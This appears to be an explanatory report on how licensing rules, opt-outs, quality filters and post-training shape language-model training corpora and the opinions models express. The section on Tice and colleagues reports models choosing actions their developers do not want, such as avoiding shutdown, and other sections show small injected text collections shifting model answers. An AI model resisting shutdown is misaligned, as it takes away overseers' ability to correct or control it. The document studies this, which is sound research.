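By size, the Common Pile is 63% computer code and 13% patents. Kandpal and colleagues filtered and reweighted it before training a model on it. In the resulting mix, about 34% of the tokens come from scientific papers, about 19% from code and discussions of code on GitHub, 13% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 10% from wikis, and 9% from court opinions, patents, parliamentary debates and other official text. Only 2% come from out-of-copyright books.

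News makes up 0.04% of the Common Pile. Longpre and colleagues estimated that it makes up 11.5% of C4, which comes from the open web, or about 300 times the share. The Common Pile's news comes from 20 outlets that let anyone republish their articles, including Global Voices, the exiled Russian outlet Meduza, fact-checkers in India and Zimbabwe, the Catholic agency Fides, and Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. Many of these outlets have a cause to promote, and so a reason to let others copy their work. At least four cover Africa, a continent with no publisher in the main lists of paid deals. Ordinary commercial newspapers, which report on councils, courts and football, are almost absent.

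The Common Pile does contain informal writing. Besides Stack Exchange, it has chat logs going back to 2004 from channels for users of Ubuntu, a free operating system. Much of this is people helping each other with software. The best source of ordinary speech is probably the transcripts of 470,000 hours of YouTube videos, which include lectures, reviews and personal video diaries. The transcripts make up about 0.5% of the training mix.

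Much of Common Corpus is old writing. Its largest collection is books and periodicals whose copyright has expired, mostly from European and US libraries and archives. The next largest holds government, legal and financial documents, and about half of that comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and other web sources together supply under 4%. Langlais and colleagues compared the corpus with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. A developer limited to this corpus would therefore train on almost entirely different text.

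The amount of text in each language in Common Corpus depends more on which institutions publish freely than on how many people speak the language. English has about 969 billion tokens and French 275 billion. Latin has 36 billion and Hindi 0.46 billion, although some of the Latin may be badly scanned text that the language detector mislabeled. Maltese, which has roughly half a million speakers, has eight times as many tokens as Hindi, presumably because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than twice as many as Hindi, but a computer program wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia. A model can learn little from such text about what speakers of Maltese or Cebuano believe.

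Old text dominates the German corpus even more. Three archives of historical newspapers and one collection of public domain literature supply 79% of its tokens. The main newspaper archive runs from 1671 to 1994 but includes only public domain issues. The only other news source, the volunteer-written Wikinews, supplies 0.01%. Reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* supply 0.06%.

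In Germany, a book enters the public domain 70 years after its author's death. Thomas Mann died in 1955, so his books entered the public domain in January 2026. The books of Heinrich Böll, who wrote about postwar West Germany and died in 1985, stay protected until 2056. A model trained only on public-domain German books would learn much more about the Empire and the Weimar Republic than about the country's arguments over immigration, reunification or nuclear power. Parliamentary records cover those arguments, but in the words of politicians, and political text of all kinds makes up only 2.3% of the corpus.

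The text missing from all three corpora is mainly writing that someone still hopes to sell, such as recent novels and newspapers, and writing by people who never thought about licences. People who post complaints about their local hospital, for example, rarely add a Creative Commons notice.

### How strictly to check a licence

The contents of a free corpus also depend on how much proof of permission its builders require. People sometimes upload other people's work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". To avoid it, they left out OpenAlex (a catalogue of scholarly papers with unreliable licence information) and a large collection of YouTube transcripts, both of which Common Corpus uses. Gienapp and colleagues started from the German part of Common Corpus, and their stricter licensing and quality criteria cut it from 112 billion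 tokens to 70 billion.

Licences on web pages are especially hard to check, because a Creative Commons logo may apply only to one photograph. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 crawls from Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices, then manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text. Only 537 had applied an open licence to all their text.

What remains also depends on which licences a corpus's builders accept. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who adapts an article to share the result on the same terms. The builders of KL3M, another legally cautious corpus, rejected licences with that condition and ended up almost entirely with government documents. If a law required proof of permission for every page, large institutions with clear records would probably supply most of the remaining text.

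### How well models learn from free text

Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens from the Common Pile. They compared it with earlier models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. Across 11 tests, Comma averaged 54.7% and the first version of Meta's LLaMA averaged 53.4%.

| Test | Comma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 36.5% | 19.9% |
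| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 42.4% | 34.8% |
| Difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.8% | 44.5% |
| Practical knowledge of objects (PIQA) | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Choosing what happens next in an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 62.6% | 76.2% |

Comma's lead over LLaMA depends on the two coding tests. Without them, Comma averages 58.9% and LLaMA 59.9%. The results closely match the contents of the corpus, with Comma doing well on science and code and worst on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research in which HellaSwag scores depended heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

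"The Common Pile v0.1" also reports a more controlled comparison, in which identical small models were each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8% on seven tests, compared with 43.7% for FineWeb, 37.6% for Common Corpus and 36.2% for KL3M. Common Corpus is at a disadvantage because the tests are in English and about half of its text is not.

Langlais and colleagues tested their own models in many languages. The larger one, with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (79.7% against 79.9%). It did worse at choosing the sensible ending to a short story (52.6% against 59.4%, where guessing would score 50%). Comma has a similar weakness, but OLMo 1B, which was trained on web text, did no better on the stories, so licensing alone can't explain the difference.

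Scale is a more serious limit. Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, which meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. It averaged 57.4%, while Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but leading developers use far more text than these corpora contain.

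All these tests measure ability. A model trained on few blogs may be worse at predicting what someone does after dropping a plate. It may also represent ordinary people's opinions poorly for the same reason, but neither research team tested this.

### Adding publishers' books and newspapers in Norway

The Norwegian government wanted to know how valuable copyrighted text was to AI before designing a scheme to pay authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on the resulting project, Mímir. The National Library of Norway ran the project with two universities. The library has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Rightsholders' organisations agreed to the experiments.

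The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, public domain works, government reports and code. An extended corpus, 82 billion words in total, added books and newspapers that publishers control, and more foreign-language text to keep the balance of languages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of steps and tested both on 28 Norwegian tasks.

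The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average. To find out which material helped, the researchers continued training the base model on different parts of the publishers' text. Newspapers alone raised its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%, although the model then wrote more varied text. That variety adds little to scores on tests of comprehension, translation and factual knowledge, and the researchers recommend designing better tests of what fiction contributes.

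These figures probably overstate the value of the publishers' text. The extended corpus had twice as many words, so the model trained on it saw the same text fewer times during training, and adding a different kind of text might also have helped. The models that received only newspapers or only books also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model they were compared with.

Still, the benefit from newspapers contrasts with Fan and colleagues' finding that removing news publishers barely affected an English model's general knowledge. A language with about five million speakers probably has fewer sites that republish the news, which may explain the difference.

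The advantage nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. They suggest that Mistral may have already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that it may have already seen similar material. Training the models to follow about 5,000 written instructions also seemed to narrow the gap.

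A small country could therefore build a capable model without its publishers' text by starting from a foreign model. Where that model lacks information about Norway, it may fall back on assumptions from English-language text. The Norwegian tests include some on social bias and common misconceptions, but they don't compare the model's opinions with those of Norwegians.

After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of even the base models, which had been trained on newspaper text that they had earlier allowed to be used for language technology. The researchers removed about a billion words of this text from the training data and trained new models, which performed about as well.

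### Apertus and breadth under an opt-out rule

The Swiss Apertus models show that a corpus can respect owners' objections and still be broad. After removing opted-out pages from old and new crawls, the developers still had 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the training text, or roughly six trillion tokens, is in languages other than English, making the non-English portion three times the size of the entire Common Corpus.

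The *Apertus* report also describes a way to reduce copying. The training procedure skips the penalty for some of the tokens in each passage, so the model never learns the passage in full. The developers found that this largely prevented the model from reproducing text word for word, even text that appeared 128 times in training. This lowers the legal risk from memorised passages without removing any group's writing from the training data.

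The developers say the two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, are the strongest fully open models of their size on multilingual tests. They trained the models to answer users in 149 languages and tested them in 94, including many African languages that developers of open models had previously ignored.

The figure of 1,811 languages needs some caution. Even before anyone opts out of AI training, the web often has little text in the smallest languages beyond Bible translations and Wikipedia articles. A model may learn such a language's grammar from missionaries' translations without learning how its speakers disagree with each other.

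### Whether a permission rule could be as broad

Apertus's breadth comes from text written by people who never said anything about AI training, such as a Yoruba blogger who has never heard of robots.txt. A rule requiring permission would exclude most of them.

Common Corpus gives a rough idea of what remains. The nine languages with the most text in it are English, French, German, Spanish, Latin, Italian, Polish, Greek and Portuguese. European languages are well represented because European governments, courts and libraries have spent decades digitising text and releasing it. A rule requiring permission would favour languages with institutions like these, regardless of how many people speak them.

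Permission can sometimes cover much more text, as it did in Norway. A national library already held nearly all the country's books, and a few organisations could represent their publishers. But the agreement was for research, and the models trained on the copyrighted books and newspapers stayed private. A similar agreement would also be hard to reach for informal writing, since no organisation represents people who comment on websites. Paid licences could add newspapers and recent books in the languages that buyers care about most.

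A rule that limits training to permitted text could produce a corpus with many languages but few kinds of writing in most of them. For a smaller language, the corpus might contain only laws, an encyclopedia and some old books.

### How much developers' own filters narrow a corpus

Quality filters, like licensing rules, can remove people's writing from training data. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, and the filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy.

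*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to examine whose pages ten filters removed. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some language filters failed to recognize English from certain parts of the world.

Filters can remove far more text than opt-outs do. FineWeb-Edu, the corpus in Fan and colleagues' experiments, keeps about 1.3 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, because a program judged the rest less educational. Removing opted-out sites then removed another 8%.

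The Common Pile allows a closer comparison because it reports the size of each source before and after filtering. Filtering removed 3% of the largest collection of scientific papers and 97% of a collection of about 330,000 independent wikis, which shrank from 437.5 to 13.7 gigabytes. Much of the removed wiki text was probably duplicate or nearly empty pages, and some wikis had copied song lyrics. But the filters also dropped short pages, and the source they cut most heavily was written by volunteers.

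Kandpal and colleagues then reweighted the sources for training. They cut patents from 36% of the filtered text to 4% of the training mix, because patents are repetitive and oddly worded, and raised the largest collection of scientific papers from 10% to 27%. Overall, the reweighting shifted about 47% of the mix from some sources to others (a total variation distance of 0.47). By comparison, removing 8% of a corpus through opt-outs can shift the mix by at most 8%.

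Under an opt-out rule, developers' choices about quality probably have more effect than licensing on whose writing a model learns from. Licensing matters more if developers may use only text that is free to use, because reweighting can't add writing that the data lacks. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their news articles six times, and news still made up only 0.04% of the training mix.

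## How the mix of training text changes a model's opinions

Opt-outs, licences and quality filters change the share of training text that comes from each kind of author. How much this changes a model's opinions depends on what the model learns from text by people who disagree.

### A model as a mixture of authors

Web pages contradict one another, but a single page usually has one author with fairly consistent views. A model therefore predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of person is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a passage that starts by claiming rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the passage plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does would believe.

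Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author, and nothing in the text identified the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on the articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and the rest only with the third. Andreas could read the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Setting that state to the average for the first type made the network write like that type 89% of the time.

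For real authors, the same idea becomes a weighted sum over groups:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*g* P(*g* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *g* is a group of authors. P(*g* | *x*) is the probability that someone from the group is writing, given the prompt. P(*y* | *x*, *g*) is the probability that such a writer would give the answer. By Bayes' rule, P(*g* | *x*) is proportional to the group's share of the corpus multiplied by how likely the group is to write something like the prompt.

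Suppose rural residents wrote 10% of the text in a corpus about closing a city centre to cars, and 20% of them favour closure, compared with 80% of the other writers. If a prompt gives no hint about who is writing, the model favours closure 74% of the time. Suppose a user then asks for a rural resident's view, in words that are 50 times as common in rural writing as elsewhere. The weight on rural authors rises to 85%, and the model favours closure 29% of the time, fairly close to the true 20%. The table shows how removing rural text from the corpus affects both answers.

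| Rural text removed | Rural share of the remaining text | In favour by default | In favour when speaking as a rural resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 74% | 29% |
| Half | 5.3% | 77% | 36% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.1% | 79% | 59% |

Removing nine-tenths of the rural text moves the model's default opinion by about five points. It moves the model's answer in the role of a rural resident by about 30 points, so that in this role the model supports a policy that most rural residents oppose. This calculation assumes that the model still represents rural residents' opinions accurately and only assigns too low a probability to the writer being one of them.

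In practice, cutting rural text would also make the model's estimate of rural opinion less precise. If a model learned a group's opinion the way a pollster does, an estimate of 20% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points when based on 10,000 passages and 4 points when based on 100. A more distinctive prompt would make the model more likely to draw on rural writing, but it wouldn't make the estimate more precise. If the user's words were 1,000 times as common in rural writing as in other writing, the model would answer in favour of closure 25% of the time even after the largest cut.

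*SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, describes a similar mixture with one component per author or demographic group. It cites a mathematical result that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model follow any component. If the corpus contains no text by a group, the model has no component for that group and can draw only on what other people wrote about it.

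A group's share of the training text only roughly predicts its influence on a model's opinions. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when factual claims conflicted, models preferred those written like a newspaper to those written like a novel. A likely reason is that newspaper-style text agrees more often with the rest of the training data. If the same is true of opinions, removing newspapers could change a model's opinions more than their share of tokens suggests.

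### Early experiments with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of similar size. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements yield an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

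Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest reported change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most changes were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on a 20-point scale, and the news collections moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the models to the extremes.

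These shifts also affected practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. The versions previously trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate speech against Black people, at about 90% compared with 88 to 89% for those trained on right-leaning text. The right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against white people. Versions from each side were also more likely to flag false claims from the other side's media. The partisan versions combined were better at detecting false claims than the best single version (90.9% against 88.6%), although combining models often helps regardless of their politics.

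Text can reveal its readers' opinions as well as its writers'. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) reports that models adapted to particular online news, television or radio sources predicted how those sources' audiences responded to US surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were most accurate for people who followed the media closely. If a newspaper opts out, the training data may therefore lose some evidence of its readers' opinions.

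### Adding state-scripted news

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining copies of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, each on one of three collections of Chinese text. The first contained news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. The second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates. The third was a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Every version then went through the same English-language post-training.

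Waight and colleagues asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

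If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens, 6,400 of them would total about 6 million tokens, while Llama 2's original corpus had two trillion. Such a small addition probably had so much effect because the original corpus contained little Chinese and because the articles were added near the end of training. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Still, the experiment suggests that when a model's training data includes little text on a subject, a few thousand articles from one source can change its answers.

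### Replacing one encyclopedia with another

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, kept the subjects of the training text the same and changed who had written about them. They took 52,304 articles that exist both in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, and fine-tuned copies of two Qwen3 models on one version or the other. (Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller collection.)

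Each model then debated simulated users over five turns, and the researchers recorded how often it endorsed a user's argument. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For instance, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state is overreaching.

The 8-billion-parameter model endorsed left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing ones after training on Wikipedia, and 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The choice of encyclopedia affected the larger model less, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use. Training on Wikipedia changed the smaller model's tendencies little, perhaps because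 its original training data already included Wikipedia.

### Changing the corpus from the start

All of these experiments trained a finished model on more text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They studied how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour, rather than its political opinions. Their test gives the model a situation and two actions to choose from, one that its developers would want and one that they wouldn't, such as avoiding shutdown.

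The model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the unwanted action 45% of the time. For a second model, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to find documents about AI or about hostile non-human characters, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. Replacing these with other documents cut the rate to 31%. For a third model, they added artificial documents in which AI systems behave well to the ordinary corpus. These made up about 1% of the text and cut the rate to 9%. Adding a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving badly instead raised the rate to 51%.

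Adding text on one side therefore had a much larger effect than removing nine times as much text on the subject as a whole. If political opinions respond similarly, licensing text from an underrepresented group could do more good than withholding a similar amount would do harm. But Tice and colleagues had AI models write about 2,800 documents for each test question in one set, and no real collection of licensed text would be so closely targeted. The added text helped almost as much on a second set of questions that had no documents written for them, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference to the rate on that set.

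### Varying the proportions step by step

None of those studies shows how a model's opinions change as the mix shifts gradually. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest. They selected American survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They then built 11 sets of training examples, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set.

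When the models had to answer immediately, they exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. For instance, a model trained on a set in which 70% of the examples came from one group sided with that group on more than 70% of the questions. This happened with every training method in the study. When the models reasoned before answering, the proportions in their answers roughly matched those in the training set.

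The models also shifted, though less, on questions that the training hadn't covered. Most of that shift came as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, so a change in the mix may affect opinions most when the text is fairly evenly divided. However, the post-training examples were survey questions and answers, which state opinions much more directly than ordinary web text does.

### Models trained on a different century

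Researchers have also trained models almost entirely on old text. The corpus behind *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) stops in that year, and 97.68% of it comes from Harvard Library's books. The model's developers say it reflects one possible worldview of 1913 and warn that it may produce offensive content.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia" as an antisemitic newspaper column, and one included a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. Because the first prompt named the subject, the test shows that the models can produce such prejudice, but not how often they would do so unprompted. A corpus limited to public domain books and newspapers, like much of the German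 Commons, would contain much similar writing.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested ways to make modern models write like people of an earlier period. Fine-tuned models produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic period writing. The paper tentatively concludes that a model may need period prose in its pretraining to represent historical perspectives reliably. If the same is true of living communities, a developer that leaves a group's writing out of pretraining may not be able to restore the group's perspective later by fine-tuning on a small collection of that writing.

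### Tracing a finished model's opinions to its corpus

Another approach is to compare a finished model's opinions with its training text, as *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* does for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each model's pretraining text and used other AI models to label them. On average, about 5% of the documents were political. Each corpus had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

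The researchers scored each training set on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, by comparing the number of documents for and against. They scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Across the pairs of models and training sets, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 but only 0.66 for Pythia, a result that could have been chance because many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

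This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The corpora are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably correlate well even with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The researchers say the correlations don't prove that changing the text would change the opinions.

Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived largely from Common Crawl, shared long sequences of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese text, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other sites had copied most of this writing. An opt-out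 by the original publisher would have removed little of it.

They also found signs of the same influence in commercial models, whose training text is secret. GPT-3.5 gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, the GPT and Claude models tended to favour a government more in the local language where the press was less free. Training text could explain this pattern, but countries with a controlled press also differ from others in many other ways. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* has a similar limitation. It found that models' views differed by language and by the region where they were built, but region affects a developer's moderation policies as well as its choice of text.

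### Comparing models with public opinion surveys

Opinion surveys give researchers a fixed set of questions and a known spread of human answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) turned American surveys by the Pew Research Center into a test called OpinionQA. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers compare the probability the model gives each option with the share of people who chose it. GlobalOpinionQA, which Anthropic researchers published the same year, makes this comparison across countries, using questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

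OpinionQA takes the order of the options into account when it measures how closely a model's answers match the public's. Its score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of options and *W* is the share of answers that would have to move to match the public, multiplied by the number of steps they would move. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 20% disagree. One model's answers are split 40%, 40% and 20%, and another's are split 40%, 20% and 40%. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the public, but the first model scores 0.9 because a fifth of its answers would have to move one step, and the second scores 0.8 because a fifth would have to move two.

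The 2023 study found that one OpenAI model expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is far more uniform than the views of any large group of Americans. Recent models still tend to lean left on standard tests. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models with three sets of questions. On the Political Compass Test, all six scored left of centre, between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2.

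### How far to trust the answers

These scores depend partly on who seems to be asking. When the same audit presented the asker as a conservative Republican without changing the questions, the answers changed substantially. Some of the apparent lean may therefore come from a model inferring that researchers who give it political questionnaires are on the left.

The wording of a question also affects the opinion a model gives. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed commercial models. Wording also affected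 the models' answers when they wrote free text instead of choosing an option.

The mixture account predicts this pattern, because the phrase "illegal immigrants" is more common in right-leaning writing and so raises the model's weight on right-leaning authors. A model that has learned to agree with its users would behave the same way, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

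Requiring an immediate choice among fixed options causes further problems. Liu and colleagues' results show that the same model can appear to exaggerate its training mix or to match it, depending on whether it reasons before answering. Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. To account for this, the researchers who compared models with their corpora rephrased, negated and reversed each statement, and collected 2,160 answers to each one. A study that asks each question once may mostly measure such quirks. The Political Compass Test also has unclear scoring, vague statements and a focus on Western debates, as Feng and colleagues note.

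Even a reliable questionnaire records only whether a model agrees with a position, so it can miss how the model treats the people who defend it. By the last turn of Elbouanani and colleagues' debates, before any training on the encyclopedias, the models endorsed users defending the same conservative position 37.0% of the time if the users were left-wing and 10.8% of the time if they were far-right. The models also judged real arguments from the website Debate.org, where they preferred left-wing participants in 61% of their debates and right-wing participants in 33% of theirs. The models' preferences matched the human voters' only slightly more often than chance.

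### How large a change in the mix it takes

These experiments measured different things, so their results don't convert into a single rate of change.

| Experiment | Change in the training text | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Extra pretraining on news or Reddit text, mostly partisan | RoBERTa's scores moved 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, on 20-point scales |
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 scripted articles added | Answers more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time |
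| Elbouanani and colleagues | 52,304 Grokipedia articles used instead of Wikipedia's | Gap between left-wing and right-wing users shifted by 14.4 points (smaller model) and 8.5 points (larger model) |
| Tice and colleagues | 9.3% of documents, mostly about AI, replaced | Unwanted choices fell from 45% to 31% |
| Tice and colleagues | About 1% of targeted documents added | Unwanted choices fell from 45% to 9% |

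In every case, the researchers concentrated the change on the subject they were testing, applied it late in training, or both. Opt-outs do neither. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, they removed about 8% of the tokens, close to the 9.3% that Tice and colleagues replaced, but the lost text covered thousands of subjects and came from sites on all sides.

By a rough calculation, opt-outs are likely to change a model's overall politics only a little. Olmo 3's main corpus has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 19.6% of left-leaning news outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones opted out. If the sites behind all the political documents opted out at those rates, the ratio would fall to 1.48, and the left-leaning share of these documents would drop from 64% to 60%. The real change would probably be smaller, because other kinds of site opt out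 less often than news outlets.

Judging by the Common Pile, a rule that allowed only openly licensed text would remove nearly all news from the training mix. That would be a much bigger change than any of these experiments tested, apart from the historical models.

Opt-outs can also drastically change who supplies a particular kind of text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media, which includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets under government control. Government-controlled outlets supplied about 60% of the English state media pages until mid-2024 and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. These percentages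 apply 2025 ratings of state control to every year. With 2022 ratings, the 93% falls to 82%.

State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Based on the combined figures, controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Shares this small are unlikely to affect what a model says about taxes or abortion, but they could affect its answers about a small country's foreign policy if that country's state news agency supplies much of the English text on the subject.

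Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages. The Scottish Gaelic state media pages all come from editorially independent broadcasters. If those broadcasters opted out, Scottish Gaelic would lose nearly as large a share of its text as English has lost to all opt-outs combined, and probably most of its professional journalism.

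## How far later training and machine-written text override the original mix

Developers also put the models that people use through post-training, where they choose which answers to encourage. A company that dislikes an opinion its model learned from web text can train the model to stop expressing it. One could therefore argue that the corpus supplies grammar and facts, the company supplies the values, and copyright rules change little that users would notice. This argument has some force, because opt-outs probably shift a corpus's overall politics by only a few points, while post-training can shift a model's opinions much further.

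### How post-training moves an opinion

Developers usually start by collecting questions with a good reply to each and training the model on them with the same penalty as in pretraining, −log *p*. If every reply about city centres favours closing them to cars, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer every time, whatever proportions it learned from the corpus.

Ratings usually come next. People or AI models compare several answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the result for an ideal case:

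P_after(*y* | *x*) ∝ P_before(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, and β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. With only two views, training multiplies the odds of the one with the higher reward by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between their rewards. The table shows the results when that factor is 20.

| Chance of the better-rated view before training | Chance after training |
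|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

A small gap in ratings can thus turn an even split into near-unanimity. But the training multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so a view that almost never appears in its answers stays rare. Much stronger training would in theory raise even the last row close to 100%, but raters usually judge answers that a model has produced, and they seldom see one that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing.

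Developers often apply written principles through examples and ratings too. A developer might write that its model should stay neutral on abortion, then have an AI model write or rate answers according to that principle. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the principles from the effect of the examples and ratings based on them.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to write their own principles for an AI model. The main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, which mostly concern how a model should behave rather than which side it should take. Participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, while alignment with values averaged 54, with far more disagreement among participants.

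### Which stage sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people had written for the PRISM dataset. For a question such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting immigration, opposing it or neutral.

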